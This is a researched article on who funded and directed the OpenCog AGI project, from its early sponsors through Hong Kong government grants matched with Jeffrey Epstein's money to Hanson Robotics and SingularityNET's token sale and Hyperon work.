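# Who has funded and directed OpenCog: the OpenCog Foundation's money, leadership and governance

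## How OpenCog began and who paid for it before the Hong Kong grants

OpenCog is an open-source software project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across the full range of tasks people can handle. The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel has led it since its launch in 2008. The project had no legal body of its own in its first years. The OpenCog Foundation, which describes itself as a non-profit, was founded in 2011, according to its profile on LittleSis, a database of ties between organisations. Before that, the project relied on three sponsors, which were Goertzel's company Novamente LLC, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, a US nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), and Google.

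*The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki in early 2009, distinguished a general software framework from one particular design for a mind. The core of the framework is the AtomSpace, a database that stores knowledge as a graph. To record that cats are animals, a program stores one item for "cat", one for "animal" and a third that links the two. It then attaches numbers to the link for how probable the statement is and how much confidence it deserves. Each item, or "atom", exists only once and never changes, but the numbers attached to it can change constantly. A scheduler, the CogServer, runs other programs as plug-ins that search this shared graph and rewrite parts of it. The early plug-ins included Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises, and MOSES, which evolves small programs to fit a task.

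The design, called OpenCog Prime or CogPrime, is mostly Goertzel's own work. It is a plan for combining such parts into a human-level intelligence, starting with a robotic or virtual toddler that people could teach.

The owner of open-source code keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission to read, run, change and pass on the code. OpenCog uses the GNU Affero General Public License, which adds a condition that anyone who distributes a changed version, or lets other people use one over a network, must offer them the changed source code on the same terms. A sponsor can steer the project by paying programmers to work on one thing rather than another, but it cannot withdraw the published code when it leaves. Anyone who dislikes the direction of the work can copy the code and develop it separately, which is called forking.

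### Novamente's code and staff

Goertzel dates OpenCog's design to about 1996. From 1998 to 2001 his 45-person research team prototyped it at an earlier company, Webmind Inc., and from 2001 a smaller group continued the work at Novamente. That group wrote a proprietary system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, and in 2008 Novamente released part of the engine's code as the basis of OpenCog. The project's code history begins on 21 January 2008.

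OpenCog's wiki listed Novamente as a founding sponsor that contributed mainly "personnel and other resources", and SIAI as the major contributor of funding. So Novamente mostly gave code it had already paid for and the time of people who knew how the code worked.

This inheritance had a drawback, which Goertzel described on his blog in October 2010. He estimated that Novamente and OpenCog had by then implemented about 40% of the CogPrime design, "depending on how you measure it". Apart from the core infrastructure, the developers had largely chosen which parts to build based on what was useful for Novamente's commercial projects, rather than what would make the best platform for AGI. Customers pay for components that are useful by themselves, but CogPrime relies on many components working together. Goertzel conceded that 40% of a brain does not give you 40% of what a whole brain can do.

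### The Singularity Institute's programmers

SIAI announced its sponsorship of OpenCog in its *February 2008 Update* (2008), an email newsletter that a subscriber reposted on a blog the next day. The newsletter described OpenCog as a long-term initiative led by Goertzel. David Hart, SIAI's Director of Open Source Projects and the head of a company named Atlantis Blue, helped manage the project. SIAI had also brought in Gustavo Gama, a systems programmer, and Joel Pitt, an AI engineer finishing a PhD, to produce the first release. According to the wiki, SIAI funded Gama full-time and Pitt part-time from January 2008.

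Goertzel was both chief executive of the company that supplied the code and Director of Research at SIAI, the charity that paid people to develop it. SIAI stated both posts in the newsletter. Goertzel's 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, is the fullest account of the relationship by anyone involved. In it, he wrote that he never directed any research at SIAI apart from OpenCog. A member of SIAI later added that Goertzel never drew a salary there.

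No published figure shows how much SIAI spent on OpenCog alone. The nearest figure comes from an early draft of SIAI's plans, dated 9 January 2008 and marked as subject to change, which budgeted $188,000 for research out of a total of about $391,000. The draft listed two core research projects, OpenCog and research fellowships, so $188,000 is the most SIAI then planned to spend on OpenCog. The true amount was probably a good deal lower. In the discussion under *siai fundraising*, a 2011 draft analysis of SIAI's accounts, SIAI research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky said he earned roughly $84,000 a year in this period. If his salary came out of the same research budget, about $100,000 was left for everything else.

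The tax filings add little. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in a database of charity filings, has extracted figures only from 2010 onwards, but the 2008 and 2009 returns are on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page. A LessWrong user with no affiliation to SIAI worked through them for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), the finished version of the draft analysis, and sorted the spending into categories such as officers' pay, contracts, travel and programmes, without a separate line for OpenCog. For 2008 SIAI filed the short version of the form. Its 2009 return describes the Singularity Summit (its annual conference), a scheme for visiting fellows, and Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, but not OpenCog. Charities have to describe only their three largest programmes on the form, so SIAI may still have spent a smaller sum on OpenCog that year.

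### Google's summer students

The third sponsor was Google, through its Summer of Code programme. Google pays students to write open-source software over a summer, and the accepted projects supply the mentors. OpenCog got eleven students in 2008 and took part again in 2009. The programme gave the project labour and some publicity, but no money for permanent staff, and it took up the mentors' time.

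Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) describes four of the 2008 projects. Its byline on Open Hub, a directory of open-source projects, shows that Goertzel wrote it, so the praise in it comes from a leader of the project.

- Filip Maric replaced the core algorithm of the link parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of English sentences, with one based on a Boolean satisfiability solver. (Such a solver searches for a combination of true and false values that meets a set of logical conditions.) Goertzel reported that it found the best parses faster than the old algorithm. It still needed a couple of months' work in November.
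- Cesar Maracondes, with Pitt as mentor, made progress on moving PLN from a proprietary codebase into OpenCog, and helped to get OpenCog running on Apple computers.
- Bhavesh Sanghvi wrote a graphical interface for OpenBiomind, a sister project for analysing biological data, so that biologists would not have to type commands.
- Paul Cao added a new machine learning technique to OpenBiomind and tried it on real biological data, with results that Goertzel called good.

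Half of these highlights are for OpenBiomind, not OpenCog proper. Goertzel was also chief executive of Biomind, so this work too was close to his businesses. The PLN project best shows how the early funding fitted together. Google was paying a student, under a mentor on SIAI's payroll, to open-source what was almost certainly Novamente's code. Months after the 2008 release, PLN, a reasoning system central to the design, was still only partly in OpenCog, so the code was not all handed over at once.

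### Why the institute stopped paying

SIAI's funding of OpenCog most likely ended during 2009, though nobody involved has given an exact date. OpenCog still listed SIAI as a major funder early that year, and Goertzel still appeared as SIAI's Director of Research at its summit in October. A year later he had given up the title. Goertzel says the relationship "diminished substantially" when Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had announced the sponsorship, handed leadership of SIAI to Michael Vassar. By his account, SIAI then decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and he dropped the title "after a bit of delay". OpenCog is also missing from the main programmes in the 2009 return, which fits this order of events.

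The reason is harder to pin down, because Goertzel told this story in the middle of an argument about something else. He wrote the post to reject what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He could find no careful statement of the case, so he put one together himself from four claims that he had often heard around SIAI:

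1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its designers have proved the system friendly, a takeoff will very probably produce something that does not respect humans' right to exist.

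Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the other three. He accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a system able to run on real computers would be safe. He proposed instead to build early, limited systems such as artificial toddlers, study their behaviour and ethics, and develop a theory from the results. OpenCog was an attempt to do this, so anyone who accepts the four claims has good reason not to fund it. Goertzel made part of this connection himself when he wrote that SIAI's researchers were doing no practical AGI work because of the Scary Idea. He mentioned only the change of leadership and focus when he wrote about OpenCog specifically.

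In its February 2008 newsletter, SIAI acknowledged "obvious risks" in developing AGI in the open, but reasoned that OpenCog would at first fall so far short of AGI that the deeper ethical problems would arise only later. It also pointed readers to Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who held that a broad community of developers can provide oversight that a small, closed team cannot. Three years later, SIAI staff took a much harder line in an interview with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the notes Karnofsky (2011) published, they argued that releasing knowledge of general use for building AGI could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission". They were explaining why SIAI had no patents or commercial products, and the notes do not mention OpenCog. It is hard to see how an organisation that believed this could have kept sponsoring an open-source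 AGI project, but the interview took place in February 2011, well after the support had ended, so it cannot show what Vassar or the board thought in 2009.

People inside SIAI have given another explanation, which has less to do with danger. One member wrote that Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund a project of Goertzel's, "but that's it", and described Goertzel as a long-time opponent of SIAI's ideas. Separately, someone from SIAI listed OpenCog among the steps it had taken to look more credible. Critics had said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, but nothing changed after SIAI took on OpenCog. By these accounts, the sponsorship was Emerson's decision as director and ended after he left.

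A change of leadership and priorities explains the end of SIAI's support for OpenCog better than a shortage of money does. *SIAI—An Examination* attributes SIAI's 2008 deficit, the only one in the years it covers, to spending down a surplus from 2007. In 2009 SIAI lost $118,803 to theft by a contractor, nearly a fifth of the $631,794 in gross receipts that it reported to Karnofsky for that year. But the theft came to light after the handover that Goertzel blamed for the cooling, since Vassar was already the one writing to donors about it in December 2009. SIAI also started its visiting fellows scheme in 2009, so it evidently had money for new work other than OpenCog. Fear of AGI probably helped to set SIAI's new priorities, but no one from SIAI has given it as the reason for dropping OpenCog.

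### The position in October 2010

Goertzel's quarrel with SIAI's supporters had started over money. Earlier that month he had written on his blog that he had a software framework, people able to do the work, and a nearly finished 900-page book on how to build human-level AGI, and that he lacked only "proper funding". In the comments, readers who shared SIAI's view told him they were glad he didn't have the funding.

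Goertzel estimated that fast progress would cost $25 million, enough to employ 33 people for five years: ten AI developers, five programmers on the infrastructure, five on robotics, five on a virtual world, five people in support roles, a business manager, Goertzel himself and his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin. At $130,000 each, salaries and overheads came to about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. He thought $13 million would be enough in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China, or $10 million with more local staff. He expected the project to produce an artificial toddler, perhaps in three years and perhaps in eight. He was trying to raise money when he gave these figures, and he admitted that timing is hard to estimate and that several PhD-sized research problems remained unsolved.

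Goertzel had spoken to people rich enough to fund the project. They were interested but not confident that it would succeed, and when they asked an AI expert at their local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He had concluded that only a spectacular demonstration would persuade them, but he saw that the demonstration itself would take a lot of money.

He had much less to work with in 2010. Some graduate students at Xiamen University in China were applying OpenCog to robots. Novamente could still fund a little OpenCog work through application projects that also improved the infrastructure. He did not list SIAI among his resources. His main hope was a new arrangement to pay a handful of people to work full-time on an OpenCog application for two years. He called it close to certain but would not yet give details.

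## Hong Kong government grants and the private money that unlocked them

In early October 2010, Goertzel would not describe an arrangement that was almost certainly a research grant from the Hong Kong government. OpenCog announced the grant on 26 October as its largest funded research project so far, and a copy of the post survives on LittleSis' *M-Lab Hong Kong Polytechnic University and OpenCog Foundation have/had a generic relationship*. Two more grants followed, and the three kept a team of OpenCog programmers working at Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) until at least 2015. Each grant required a company to pay a tenth of the cost. Novamente paid this share but had little money of its own, and much of what it paid came from Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier jailed in Florida after a 2008 plea deal that included a charge involving a minor.

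### How the 90/10 rule worked

Hong Kong's legislature set up the Innovation and Technology Fund (ITF) in 1999 to help local manufacturing and service industries upgrade their technology, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Latest Progress of the Innovation and Technology Fund and Funding Injection Proposal* (2024). The ITF pays for applied research but wants industry to share the cost. Under the current rules in StartmeupHK's *Innovation and Technology Support Programme (ITSP)*, a project with commercial potential can last up to 24 months, and industry must sponsor at least 10% of it. The OpenCog grants followed the same pattern:

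1. PolyU hosted the project, and Gino Yu of M-Lab, its laboratory for digital entertainment, led it.
2. Novamente, as the industry sponsor, promised 10% of the cost and had to get the money to PolyU by fixed dates.
3. The ITF paid the other 90%, or nine dollars for every dollar from the sponsor.
4. Most of the money went on salaries for a team that worked in a PolyU laboratory.

Yu was principal investigator, the academic formally in charge, but Goertzel directed much of the research. Under the 2010 announcement, he had "oversight" of the AI work. In a description of the later robot project that LittleSis copied, he wrote that he was lead corporate sponsor and "very hands-on in helping direct the R&D". Goertzel therefore owned the sponsoring company, led the software project that benefited and guided the staff.

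The 10% rule presumably exists to show that some company wants the results enough to pay for them. Novamente's payments were weak evidence of that, since the company belonged to Goertzel, whose software the grant would develop, and a donor supplied much of the cash. There was some outside interest, as the announcement also listed NeuroSky, Intuitive Automata, Eutechnys and Fifth Wisdom Technology as sponsors, though it did not include their contributions. Goertzel's double role did not necessarily break any rule. For a sister scheme, the Innovation and Technology Commission's *Guide to Filling in the Application Form* (2020), published several years after these grants, bars sponsors related to the lead applicant unless that applicant is a local university.

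The amounts and dates for the individual projects come from Goertzel and his colleagues. These details can be checked against the government's record, the Innovation and Technology Commission's *Approved Projects of Innovation and Technology Fund (English) (2025)* and its earlier editions.

### The game-character project, 2010–12

The first grant funded a software toolkit for making intelligent video game characters. OpenCog put the funding at US$380,000 over two years. In an interim report to Epstein's foundation, OpenCog Hong Kong (2011) put Novamente's 10% at roughly US$40,000, which is consistent with a tenth of the announced sum (US$38,000) after rounding.

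Novamente owed its share in two instalments of about US$20,000. For the first, Epstein's foundation gave the money to Humanity+, a transhumanist nonprofit in which Goertzel held office, and Humanity+ passed it on to Novamente. The money probably took this route because a charitable foundation can give to another nonprofit more easily than to a private company. OpenCog's announcement named "Epstein Interests and Humanity+" as Novamente's partners in supplying the private share.

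The team had expected to pay the remaining US$20,000 in September 2011, but then learned that Hong Kong's rules set a non-negotiable deadline of the end of May. The interim report is dated May 2011, so it also served as a reminder to the donor. In a 2011 email quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026), Goertzel asked Epstein whether he was "game to donate the additional $10K" and added that he could not afford it himself. Goertzel's later list of donations includes US$10,000 from Epstein for 2011, so Epstein probably paid at least part of this instalment. It is unclear who paid the rest.

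The budget was meant to cover a team leader with an AI doctorate, three other AI programmers, a game programmer and an artist. The project formally began at the start of October 2010, but most of the staff came from overseas, and visa problems slowed hiring. Joel Pitt, whom the Singularity Institute had paid to work on OpenCog in 2008, arrived from New Zealand in November as team leader. Jared Wigmore, also from New Zealand, followed in late December to work on probabilistic inference and pattern mining. Two graduate students from Xiamen University, Troy Huang and Zhenhua Cai, came in January for a year. The artist, Cord Krohn, and the game programmer, Lester Lam, started in November, and Lam left in April. The Hong Kong government paid Krohn and Lam from additional funds, so its real share of the funding was somewhat more than 90%.

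The team chose to work in a block-building game world that resembled Minecraft. OpenCog was to control a robot character that could build structures to get what it wanted, and say in simple English what it was doing and why. In one planned test, the character would watch another character build steps to reach a high object. Later, in a different place, it would want a battery that was out of reach and would have to realise that steps might help. If there were no blocks nearby, it would have to find another way up. OpenCog Hong Kong acknowledged that these tasks would be trivial if a programmer wrote a special routine for each one. The team wanted the character to manage them with general learning methods and very little feedback from people.

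By May 2011, after about half a year of work, the team reported four main advances in the AI:

- OpenPsi, a new system for motivation and emotion, replaced OpenCog's old system of goals. It follows a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which a creature has basic needs that rise and fall and that decide what it does next. Joscha Bach, who had built an AI system on the same theory, visited in April to help.
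- A pattern miner searched the AtomSpace for combinations that kept recurring. It was meant to find regularities such as "chairs and tables are often found near each other".
- A planner based on Probabilistic Logic Networks could work out simple sequences of actions.
- A perception system turned events in the game into logical statements in the AtomSpace.

The team also made it possible to write OpenCog's cognitive processes in Python, which is easier than C++, and connected OpenCog to the Unity3D game engine. That year's AGI conference had accepted three papers related to OpenCog, though only the one on OpenPsi came directly from the Hong Kong work.

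These are parts of a system, described by the people who built them in a report to their funder. The report has no example of the character solving the steps problem, which the team hoped to demonstrate in August 2011 but thought might take a month or two more. In February 2013, after the two-year grant had ended, Goertzel described OpenCog's abilities in virtual worlds as "currently being prototyped". An undated publicity draft, *Science Funder Jeffrey Epstein Launches Radical Emotional Software for the Camilla Industry*, credits the group with three finished characters (a ghost, a robot and a girl) but says that nobody had yet sold the software commercially. The project seems to have produced a good deal of working code, but it is much more doubtful that it produced a character that learned in the general way the team wanted.

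### Robots and dialogue, 2013–15

The next grant (ITS/178/12FP) funded work to move the same software from game characters to toy robots. *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence* (Goertzel 2013) gave the budget as US$342,000 from the ITF and US$38,000 from Novamente, the same US$380,000 total as before. The robots were Hanson Robokinds, small humanoids with expressive faces, and their maker contributed two of them, according to LittleSis. Goertzel told Epstein that, under the grant proposal, the software would be open source and neither the government nor the university would own rights in it.

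This money had to support six PhD students and junior programmers for two years. Even if all of it had gone on staff, it would have come to less than US$32,000 per person per year, about a quarter of the US$130,000 Goertzel had budgeted for each person in 2010. He called the result an "underfunded" university project and asked Epstein for another US$480,000. According to the summary of *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, this would pay for a senior engineer, an experienced AI researcher, a part-time systems administrator, more space and some computers. Goertzel expected these additions to double the team's productivity. He also asked for help with Novamente's matching contribution, because the company had limited funds and little commercial work.

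With the extra money, the team would have combined OpenCog with DeSTIN, a vision system from the University of Tennessee. OpenCog reasons with symbols such as "face" or "eye", while DeSTIN finds patterns in raw images. Goertzel proposed a layer to translate between them, so that a pattern in an image could suggest a concept and the concept could help DeSTIN interpret the rest of the image. The robot would then take an IQ test for preschool children, which involves answering questions, recognising pictures and moving blocks. Goertzel later wrote that this testing scheme "never got funded". According to his own list, he received US$50,000 from Epstein in 2013, about a tenth of what he had asked for.

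A separate grant for 2014–15 paid for work on conversation in ordinary language. On 17 November 2013, Goertzel emailed Epstein that the overlapping grants would support ten programmers the following year (Goertzel, 2013, *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*). Two of the people who joined the PolyU team in early 2014 came from iCog Labs, an Ethiopian software company that Goertzel had helped to start. In his emails to Epstein, Goertzel wrote much more about the dialogue project's budget and staffing than about what it achieved.

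Novamente had to pay its share of both grants by the end of 2013. In the same email, Goertzel wrote that without Epstein's help he could raise the money only by cashing in his small pension fund. The online text gives the amount as "545K", almost certainly a scanning error for "$45K". Goertzel (2014) wrote to Epstein on 4 January that "$45K" had been due at PolyU by 31 December. If US$545,000 were a 10% share, the grants would total more than US$5 million, far too much for ten junior programmers.

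The smaller figure also fits the rest of the accounts. If Novamente paid for each project in two equal halves, as it did for the game project, then US$19,000 of the US$45,000 was the second half of its share for the robots, and the remaining US$26,000 was the first half for the dialogue project. The dialogue project would then have cost about US$520,000 in total, with roughly HK$3.6 million coming from the government. The other two projects received about HK$2.6 million each, so the three grants would come to nearly HK$8.9 million. *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* (Mycroft, South China Morning Post, February 2026) gives the same total.

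Novamente missed the December deadline. The US$45,000 had reached Humanity+'s bank account but evidently left it, because in January Goertzel was asking Epstein to send it. Goertzel had already told PolyU the money was on its way. The university had not yet complained, but he expected it to soon.

### What Epstein gave

Mycroft's article drew on nearly 800 of the roughly three million pages of Epstein files that the US Justice Department had released. Mycroft found that Epstein provided at least US$113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, and that this money helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.14 million) in government grants. Mycroft also noted that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

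In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a 2026 post on his own site, Goertzel put the total at about US$360,000 over roughly seventeen years. This is compatible with Mycroft's figure, because Mycroft counted support for OpenCog over five years and Goertzel counted everything from 2001 onwards. Goertzel reconstructed his list mostly from the released emails and warned that details might be slightly off.

| Year | Amount (US$) | Purpose, according to Goertzel |
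|---|---:|---|
| 2001 | 100,000 | One-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico |
| 2009 | 2,000 | Videographer, through the Singularity Institute |
| 2009 | 10,000 | Conference sponsorship |
| 2009 | about 50,000 | Six months of work on the book *Engineering General Intelligence* |
| 2011 | 10,000 | AGI work, through Humanity+ |
| 2013 | 30,000 | Donation through Humanity+ |
| 2013 | 20,000 | Hong Kong matching contribution |
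| 2014 | 45,000 | Hong Kong matching contribution |
| 2014 | 25,000 | AI laboratory in Ethiopia |
| 2015 | 35,000 | Hong Kong matching contribution |
| 2015 | 30,000 | Analysis of medical data for longevity research |
| 2016 | 3,000 | Drinks and snacks at a conference |

The items do add up to US$360,000. But Goertzel's post says about US$100,000 of the money came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing and the rest before, while his list shows US$100,000 before and US$260,000 after. He may have swapped the two figures. The discrepancy matters because he identifies his dealings with Epstein after the conviction as his real mistake, and by that list nearly three-quarters of the money dates from then.

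The list also seems to be missing a payment. It shows nothing for 2010 and only US$10,000 for 2011, but the interim report records US$20,000 from Epstein's foundation for the game project by May 2011. The 2010 announcement already named Epstein as a backer, which supports the report. If the whole US$20,000 is missing, Epstein gave about US$380,000 in all. The three donations Goertzel labels as Hong Kong matching money total US$100,000, and the missing payment would raise that to US$120,000.

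### Leverage and influence

Goertzel has played down the importance of this money. In *After Epstein* (2026), an interview with his local newspaper, The Beachcomber, he called the amount "pretty trivial" compared with the "many tens of millions of dollars, maybe up to $50 million" that his AI projects had raised from all sources. By those figures, Epstein supplied less than 1% of the total.

That comparison is fair for Goertzel's career as a whole, but it is less useful for understanding the Hong Kong grants. If the government's HK$8.9 million was 90% of the cost, Novamente's 10% came to about US$127,000. If all of Epstein's money went to matching contributions, his US$113,000 would cover nearly nine-tenths of that, and the US$120,000 given in Goertzel's list and the interim report would cover slightly more. Epstein would then have paid for only about a tenth of the three projects, but the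 government grants depended on that matching money. Goertzel told The Beachcomber that if you put in US$25,000, the Hong Kong government would put in nine times as much.

The projects might have survived without Epstein. Goertzel says he approached hundreds of possible funders, and he might have been able to raise US$20,000 elsewhere. In 2011 he told Epstein that he would "explore other options" if the answer was no. Still, he kept going back to Epstein, often close to a deadline. In 2015, when Epstein's offences were in the headlines again, Goertzel asked him for another US$25,000. According to Yeni Şafak, an assistant suspended the funding "due to the current environment", Goertzel replied with sympathy about the bad publicity, and Epstein approved the transfer later that day.

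Goertzel says that Epstein "never tried to exert control over the research", and the surviving documents largely support this. In the interim report, the team tells Epstein's foundation what it has decided to do and does not ask for approval. But Epstein's interests may have shaped what Goertzel offered him. Goertzel remembers that Epstein was keen on IQ tests for AI, and the 2013 proposal to Epstein's foundation was built around one. That part of the work never received its funding.

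An article of 14 November 2013 announced that Epstein had backed OpenCog's Hong Kong group (copy in LittleSis, *Jeffrey Epstein has/had a position (Financial Support) at OpenCog Foundation*). Three days later Goertzel told Epstein that people kept congratulating him on a funding "windfall" and that he had to disappoint them. The following summer Epstein's foundation wanted to publish an article about iCog Labs. In *Hello from Jeffrey Epstein's Foundation*, Goertzel (2014) replied that the foundation had never funded iCog and that its OpenCog money had all gone towards the Hong Kong match. He said he did not mind a press release linking the foundation with iCog, and that support for iCog would be "awesome". Goertzel's list includes US$25,000 for the Ethiopian laboratory that year. He says the laboratory interested Epstein largely because Epstein wanted to announce that he was funding AI in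 Africa.

Goertzel now says that he deeply regrets having dealt with Epstein and that he failed to do due diligence. He says that Epstein claimed to have been framed by political enemies, and that he believed this without checking. He told The Beachcomber that the case was not big news in 2008, though the newspaper found that the New York Times, CBS News and the Guardian had covered it. He told the South China Morning Post that he took the money because funding for AGI was almost impossible to get at the time, and "when your research has essentially no funding, it's hard to say no".

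## Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET as funders and employers

While the Hong Kong grants were still running, companies that wanted OpenCog for their own products began to employ its developers, as Novamente had done earlier. Each grant funded a team for two years to do the work in its proposal, whereas a company could keep developers for as long as its money lasted but could also reassign them as its product required. Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia, was the first of these companies. SingularityNET, the blockchain-based AI platform that Goertzel co-founded in 2017, followed with far more money.

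### Hanson Robotics and Sophia

The best-documented OpenCog contributor employed by Hanson Robotics is Linas Vepstas, a programmer with a doctorate in theoretical physics. He joined OpenCog in 2007, before its public release, and worked at Novamente until 2009, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Linas Vepstas*. From 2011 to 2014 he worked on machine learning, including OpenCog's program-evolving component MOSES, at Poulin Holdings and Aidyia Limited. In 2014 he moved to Hanson Robotics, where his job was to connect what a robot senses with its understanding of language. He also worked on the robot's movements and its model of itself and its surroundings.

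Vepstas also developed and maintained OpenCog's core infrastructure, so the salary Hanson paid him probably helped people who had no interest in robots. No public list shows which other OpenCog developers Hanson paid or how much it spent on them. Goertzel was the company's chief scientist for part of this period and still held the post when SingularityNET launched in 2017.

In a text from about 2019 that LittleSis copied, the OpenCog Foundation said its software was used at Hanson for research into giving Sophia and other robots more advanced intelligence. The foundation said the software was also used for "practical control" of Sophia during the "Loving AI" trials, in which the robot acted as a meditation assistant. In September 2017, Goertzel and his colleagues ran a small pilot study in which Sophia led people through conversations and exercises in meditation, visualisation and relaxation.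 They called it an apparent success, but a small study by the robot's own developers is weak evidence that the sessions helped people.

Even the foundation claimed practical control only for the trials. Sophia became famous through interviews and stage appearances, where it often recited prewritten lines or picked stored replies as a chatbot does. People who saw Sophia on television were therefore not necessarily seeing OpenCog in use.

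The robot work produced GHOST, a tool for writing rules about what a character should say or do. GHOST used OpenPsi, the motivation system from the Hong Kong game project, to help choose between rules. The robot code stayed public under OpenCog's licence, but the developers stopped maintaining much of it, and the Hyperon team later wrote a largely new system.

Some of the programmers for these projects came from iCog Labs in Addis Ababa. Its staff wrote part of Sophia's software and did contract work on OpenCog. Hiring in Ethiopia fitted Goertzel's earlier idea of building AGI in a cheaper country.

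### The 2017 token sale

SingularityNET was designed as an online marketplace where people and programs can buy and sell AI services, with payments recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared between many computers. The OpenCog Foundation describes OpenCog as the network's "general-intelligence core". The plan gave OpenCog a place in a commercial product that also gave Goertzel a new way to raise money.

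In a token sale, or initial coin offering (ICO), an organisation creates digital tokens and sells some of them, often before the product that will use them is ready. Buyers may want to spend the tokens on the product or hope to resell them at a profit. The law firm K&L Gates (2017), in slides for a December 2017 conference, distinguished tokens that resemble shares, tokens that resemble debt, and tokens that work as advance payment for a service. SingularityNET's AGI token was mainly an advance payment. Holders could use it to trade AI services and vote on some decisions, according to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017).

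K&L Gates also wrote that token sales appealed to sellers because they were seen as a way to raise money quickly without diluting the founders' ownership or giving buyers a priority claim if the business was sold or wound up. Goertzel had spent years trying to persuade wealthy individuals one at a time. A token sale let him approach thousands of people at once without giving any of them a seat on the board.

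Sophia, as SingularityNET's "Chief Humanoid", announced the token sale at the Web Summit in Lisbon. VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription* reported that nearly 10,000 people had pledged more than $150 million before the sale opened. By the sale in December 2017, demand had reached $361 million and SingularityNET had capped individual contributions. According to FinSMEs (2017), the public sale sold out in less than 60 seconds, and SingularityNET announced that it had raised a total of $36 million.

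The $36 million was about 28 times the combined cost of the three Hong Kong projects, and more than the $25 million Goertzel had wanted in 2010 for a five-year AGI project. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, "I have finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions." But the money also had to pay for the marketplace, and no published accounts show how much of it went to OpenCog.

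The buyers received half of the one billion tokens, and CoinMarketCap lists how the rest were divided. The last column below shows each share's value at 7.2 cents a token, the average price if the $36 million bought all 500 million tokens on sale.

| Recipient | Share | Tokens (millions) | Value at 7.2 cents (US$ millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buyers in the 2017 sale | 50% | 500 | 36.0 |
| Incentives for early developers and partners | 20% | 200 | 14.4 |
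| Core team | 18% | 180 | 13.0 |
| SingularityNET's foundation | 8% | 80 | 5.8 |
| Security bounties | 4% | 40 | 2.9 |

After the sale, SingularityNET had the buyers' money, which it could spend at once, and reserves of unsold tokens, which were worth only what the market would pay for them. The team's 18% also gave the people running the project a personal interest in the token's price.

SingularityNET's legal body is a foundation, which has no shareholders, so buying tokens did not make anyone a part-owner. The foundation was probably Dutch in 2017, although FinSMEs described SingularityNET as based in Switzerland that year. It later moved from Amsterdam to Zug, a Swiss canton popular with cryptocurrency organisations, according to Newsfile's *SingularityNET Arrives In Switzerland Counseled By STORM Partners*. Goertzel said the move, which took place by spring 2024, showed a commitment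 to "the utmost transparency", but the foundation has not published accounts that would let an outsider trace money from the token sale to Hyperon.

### Paying for Hyperon

SingularityNET became the main employer of the people developing Hyperon, the new version of OpenCog. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, who did much of the early design and programming, worked for SingularityNET. Hyperon keeps the idea of a shared graph of knowledge but adds MeTTa, a programming language for AGI work. MeTTa programs can search and rewrite the graph, including the parts that hold their own code.

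SingularityNET's support was less secure than the size of its token sale suggests. While Hyperon was being planned, Goertzel said that SingularityNET's business was maturing slowly and that the work needed other funding. The original plan was for customers to buy AI services with tokens, creating steady demand for the tokens and income for the platform. Without many customers, the organisation had to rely on what it had already raised and the tokens it still held.

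SingularityNET could also create more tokens. In 2021 it replaced its AGI token one for one with AGIX, because the old token's software limited the supply to one billion. It wanted to issue another billion over 91 years on Cardano, a different blockchain. Token holders had backed the wider plan with more than 90% of the vote, according to AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*. Issued evenly, the new tokens would have amounted to about 11 million a year, worth about $800,000 at the 2017 price. They could pay for a large research team only if the price rose substantially.

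Hyperon reached its alpha release, an early version for testing, in 2024, according to Blockchain.News' *SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI*. That year SingularityNET began paying outside developers to work on Hyperon through its grant programme, Deep Funding. It published descriptions of the work it wanted, mostly programming in MeTTa, and developers applied to do it. Goertzel advertised the grants on OpenCog's mailing list in October in *Grants for developing AI code in MeTTa language* (2024). The launch press release, PR Newswire's *Democratising AI for Good* (2024), promised more than $1 million and named Goertzel as both chief executive of SingularityNET and chair of the OpenCog Foundation.

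*SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants* (Knowles, 2025) reported in February that the money went to 16 projects. The recipients lived in nine countries, including Brazil and Russia, and their subjects included quantum computing and combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Every project had to use Hyperon. The average grant was a little over $60,000, roughly a year's pay for one programmer in many of these countries. That is enough to try out an idea, but an outside developer with a single grant is unlikely to maintain the resulting code for long.

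In 2024 SingularityNET allocated $53 million to a network of computing centres for AGI research, according to Digital Money Box's *SingularityNET Puts $53 Million Toward an AI ‘Supercomputer’ and New Data Centers*. This was more than the 2017 token sale had raised and about 50 times as much as the developer grants.

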